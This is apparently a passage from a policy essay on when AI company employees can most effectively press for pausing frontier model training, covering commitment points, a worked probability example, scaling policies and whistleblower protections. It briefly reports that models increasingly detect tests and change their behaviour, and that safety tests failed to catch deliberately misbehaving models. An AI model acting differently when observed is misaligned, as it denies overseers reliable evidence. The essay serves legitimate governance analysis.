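| Commitment point | Recent example | What staff can know | What they can still change |
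|---|---|---|---|
| Computing contracts and promises to investors | Anthropic's share sale, November 2026 | Forecasts, and how earlier models behaved | Contract terms, and what the computers are for |
| Decision to start a training run | Anthropic's delay from November to January | Whether security and other safeguards are ready | Whether and when the run starts, and on what conditions |
| The run itself | OpenAI's two-week halt in summer 2026 | Test results from a partly trained model | Whether to halt, save the model and resume later |
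| Safety tests | METR's three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025 | The model's abilities and behaviour, often ambiguously | Further testing, retraining, limits on use |
| Internal use | Claude Mythos Preview, from 24 February 2026 | How the model behaves in real work | Who uses it, and for what |
| Announcement | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | How outsiders react | Which customers get it, and when |
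| Release | Anthropic's postponed launches in autumn 2026 | Whether safeguards against misuse work | Delay beforehand, restrictions afterwards |

Computing contracts commit a company to spending, but not necessarily to a particular training run, since it can use the same computers to serve customers or do safety research. Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic for delaying training by six weeks, even though Axios had estimated in the summer that roughly 40% of the stock market depended on expectations about AI. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, 11 days after its share sale raised $81 billion, the most on record. The rise may have had another cause, because Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption. Still, staff can question managers who claim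 that investors would punish such a delay.

The next commitment is the decision to start pretraining, the first stage of training. Anthropic's six-week delay was to pretraining, according to the passage of Amodei's essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), though some headlines described it as a delayed release. Amodei wrote that the company wanted better alignment, and better security for the model's weights (the settings learned in training), than it had at the time.

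Early objectors don't always have weak evidence. Employees can only guess what a model will do before it is trained, but they can already check facts about the company. For example, they can know for certain that it has not finished the security work it promised.

For Anthropic's staff, the decision also reopens in January 2027, when managers have said they will review their progress. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company plans to publish a policy framework on the speed of AI development by the middle of that month.

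Once training starts, regular tests can reopen the decision. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that technical staff report to a project's leaders on a fixed schedule, whenever a worrying ability appears, and each time "effective compute" grows by a set amount. Effective compute is the computing power behind a model, adjusted for improvements in method. In 2025 she noted that OpenAI tested at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. Over a 64-fold increase, staff would have six sets of results on which to base an objection at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

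Internal use is an easy commitment to overlook. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, for six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before release. Few outsiders can object during such a period, because they don't know what the model can do.

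Meanwhile, the company may come to rely on its models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. A demand to stop using them would now disrupt a large part of the company's work. Staff would be asking for much less if they wanted only the newest model kept out of research, because the company could keep using the previous one.

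Anthropic has also recently made concessions at both later stages. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic limited its own use of one new model while it strengthened its monitoring. The company also postponed some launches because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough.

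### Pressing early or waiting for test results

Staff who wait until release to press for a pause may be too late, as OpenAI's July incident showed. Some harm done before release is also hard to reverse. For example, someone may steal the model's weights, or a flawed model may influence the training of its successor. Withholding the model from customers afterwards will not undo either.

Waiting will not always bring better evidence. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Models increasingly detect tests and adjust their behaviour. Real use produces plenty of further evidence, but people see little of it. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50.

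Some critics think the existing evidence already justifies stopping. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious about negotiating. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks a driver who cannot see the edge should stop rather than slow down. On this view, companies might not get decisive evidence until the disaster happens.

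In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. An employee who wants him to stop altogether would have to change that belief, which probably requires strong evidence. Getting a six-week delay took much less, since Amodei already agreed that the industry should slow down.

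The main argument for waiting until a model is finished is that managers can dismiss a prediction as speculation more easily than they can dismiss a test that other employees can repeat. OpenAI staff who tested GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, had results from a finished model, and the company scrapped its release.

Staff who object on weak evidence can also lose credibility. Suppose a manager thinks a group of objectors are equally likely to be good judges, whose warnings come true 80% of the time, or poor judges, whose warnings come true 20% of the time. She would give their first warning a 50% chance of being right. If it proves wrong, she should lower the chance that they are good judges from 50% to 20%, and give their next warning a 32% chance of being right.

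Objectors can limit this damage by stating a probability. Suppose they put the chance that a training run causes serious harm at 10%, and their manager puts it at 1%. If she gives the two estimates equal weight and the run goes well, she should still give theirs a weight of about 48%, because both estimates made a safe run likely. A single safe run would disprove a prediction of certain disaster. If the company does pause, people may never learn whether the warning was right.

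### Rivals who continue

A pause is harder to win at any stage if a rival keeps working, as the opponents of the hydrogen bomb found in 1949. By Amodei's account, only a few months usually separate the leading American AI companies, and their lead over Chinese developers is seldom longer than six to 12 months. A company with a three-month lead could delay for six weeks and keep about half of it. Lifland's pause of many years would outlast any such lead, which is why he thinks it requires an international agreement. Employees should therefore be clear about how long a pause they want. Their own managers can grant a short pause, but a long one probably needs governments, so the July letter was a more suitable way to ask for it.

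A pause can also shrink a company's lead more quickly when AI development is speeding up. According to ABC News, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year before.

Amodei offers one reason rivals might copy a pause. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, employees have some influence outside their own company. But a company gives up much more by copying a pause than by copying most practices. Anthropic did not follow when OpenAI paused in August, and nobody has shown that OpenAI's example led to Anthropic's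 own delay three months later.

### A worked example

The case for waiting depends on whether the evidence improves faster than the company becomes less willing to stop. Suppose a planned model really is dangerous. An employee could object before the training run, after the first safety tests or just before release. The figures below are invented.

| Stage | Chance of decisive evidence by then | Chance that the company then stops | Chance of success |
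|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| After the first tests | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Just before release | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

If the employee has to choose one stage in advance, the middle one is best, because there is usually too little evidence before the run and the company is usually too committed just before release.

This ranking is based only on whether the company stops, not on how much harm it has already caused. If stopping before the run prevents all the harm, stopping after the first tests is better only if it still prevents more than two thirds of it, because 0.10 is two thirds of 0.15.

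The employee can do better than choosing a stage in advance, by objecting as soon as the evidence becomes decisive. There is a 0.2 chance that this happens before the run, a further 0.3 chance that it happens by the first tests, and a further 0.4 chance that it happens by release. The total chance of success is then

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.23.

This is about one and a half times the chance an employee would have by always waiting for the first tests. An employee who already has strong evidence before the run gains nothing by holding it back until a supposedly better stage.

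An advance pause condition offers another possibility. Before the run, the employee asks managers to agree that they will stop if a stated test result occurs. Managers may accept this more readily than a pause, because it costs them nothing yet and they may not expect that result. Suppose they accept with a chance of 0.4, the dangerous model triggers the condition with a chance of 0.9, and they then honour it with a chance of h. The chance of success is

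0.4 × 0.9 × h = 0.36h.

This is better than objecting after the first tests if 0.36h exceeds 0.15, that is, if h exceeds about 0.42. It is better than objecting as soon as the evidence is decisive only if h exceeds about 0.64.

If managers refuse the condition, which has a probability of 0.6, the employee can still object when decisive evidence arrives. The combined chance of success is 0.36h + 0.6 × 0.23, which is higher than the chance from relying on objections alone if h exceeds about 0.26. Asking for a condition can therefore be worthwhile even if managers will probably break it, provided the request doesn't make them less willing to listen later.

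### Whether companies keep their pause conditions

Anthropic set the best-known advance condition for a pause in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that omits this unilateral commitment.

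Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. In a separate explanation, Anthropic (2026) adds that government action had been slow and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. The research organization RAND had described the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

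Anthropic also found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that they posed little risk, but the results did not prove that the risk was serious. A slower laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such studies finish.

This difficulty weakens advance pause conditions even at an honest company. If ambiguous tests reduced the chance of triggering the condition from 0.9 to 0.5 in the worked example, the chance of success would fall to 0.2h. The condition would then be more likely to succeed than an objection made after the first tests only if h exceeded 0.75.

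Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

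Both sides have a point. Anthropic changed the rule openly, before it required the company to halt anything, so the company never refused to honour a condition that a test had triggered. But Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Staff most need a promise to pause when the company faces competition, because managers are then least likely to agree to a pause. An employee who had counted on the old rule would be no better off than if the company had broken it.

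Anthropic replaced the rule with commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model similar to its own "highly capable" one, it will delay that model until it can make a strong case for safety. It will also delay such a model if all its main competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse. In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model is highly capable if, for example, it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. Neither commitment applies to the most likely situation, in which several companies have similarly capable models and some have weak safeguards.

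Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and it paused in November. So a company that drops a pause condition may still pause, but its managers alone decide whether to do so.

Past cases allow only a crude estimate of h. Anthropic dropped its promise before it came due, which could count as 0. OpenAI partly followed its own rule in August 2026, which could count as 0.5. The average is 0.25, well below the 0.42 that the worked example requires. But in May 2025 Anthropic had kept another part of its old policy by introducing stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold. If that counts as 1, the average rises to 0.5 and the condition looks worthwhile. However, this part of the policy required only new safeguards, not a halt, and Anthropic says it could introduce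 those safeguards at reasonable cost.

These three cases suggest that companies are more likely to honour conditions that cost them little. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a fictional scenario, puts the cost of a serious halt at perhaps $2 billion a day in lost company value. In the story, the company looks for the cheapest ways to satisfy its rule instead of immediately stopping its training runs. The stock market's response to the November delay shows that investors can accept a short pause, but it doesn't show how they would respond to an open-ended one.

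An objector might therefore ask for a condition that is easy to keep and check. Anthropic is now trying one such rule. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model in research to improve the capabilities of later ones. Staff could use this time to present test results before their colleagues come to depend on the model.

A two-week wait is easy to keep because it burdens the company so little, but it may be too short to prevent much. METR had three weeks to test GPT-5, so a comparable evaluation that began when training ended would finish a week after the waiting period. Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

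Other companies' pause conditions were no firmer at the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, many drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or could veto it. Several measured their risks against those of competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. These findings predate Anthropic's change in February 2026 and OpenAI's decision in August to rewrite its rules.

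The law adds a little pressure to keep such promises. Under SB 53, a 2025 California law, a large AI developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. In the fictional scenario, a halt would cost more than $1 million a minute. A company can also revise its framework before the condition applies, as Anthropic did.

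### Making early objections count

A company could improve an early objector's chances by requiring someone to approve each training run before it starts. In the worked example, when the company has decisive evidence before the run, it stops half the time. If required approval raised this to more than three quarters of the time, objecting before the run would be better than waiting for the first tests.

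Anthropic's policy already requires its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, to decide whether each risk report is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. If their case for continuing depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission. But the company publishes these reports every three to six months, not before each training run, so a run can start between reports.

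The person signing also needs some independence from the people who want to proceed. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' policies did not describe a dedicated risk executive. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government-run AI project give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or reject the training of each new model. She would also let technical staff start an emergency pause without first persuading a manager.

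Pistillo and colleagues found that senior people at the leading companies still decide whether to start a costly training run or release a model. They expect companies to begin handing these decisions to AI agents soon. A sign-off rule would help an objector much less if an AI agent signed off, because there might be no responsible person to convince.

Employees also need a way to reach whoever signs off. Anthropic lets staff report possible violations of its policy anonymously and choose who receives the report, and it promises to protect them from retaliation. It investigates the reports and updates the board on them every quarter. In March 2026 it published changes that also let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

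This process covers failures to follow the policy, so removing the pause commitment also narrowed what staff can use it for. Under the old policy, an employee who thought safeguards were inadequate for the next level could report that continuing would break a rule. Continuing may now be allowed, which would leave the employee with only a disagreement with management. For disagreements about whether to start a run, Anthropic could adopt a channel like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, which requires managers to resolve the safety concerns they receive.

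Embedded evaluators could improve the early evidence. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to Johnson. Outsiders who see internal data before a run can confirm an employee's claim that safeguards are missing, and they do not depend on the company for promotion. They can also report whether the company has met a pause condition. Managers may still proceed with a run if they are free to disregard these findings. Amodei has suggested that a new law could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is necessary.

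Legal protection matters most to staff who have failed to persuade anyone inside the company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, recommended clear protection for whistleblowers. SB 53, which California passed three months later, protects employees responsible for managing catastrophic risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public. It also covers reports that the company has broken the law, including by not following its own published framework. If that framework says in advance when the company will pause, it could therefore help an objector even if the company ignores it, because the law would protect the objector for reporting the breach.

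An employee who objects before a training run may struggle to show a specific danger because the model does not exist yet. Hastings-Woodhouse identified the same problem in the federal law that protects government contractors' staff. She suggested protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Until lawmakers adopt a broader test like this, an employee who can document that a promised safeguard is missing will usually be in a stronger legal position than one who predicts what an untrained model will do.
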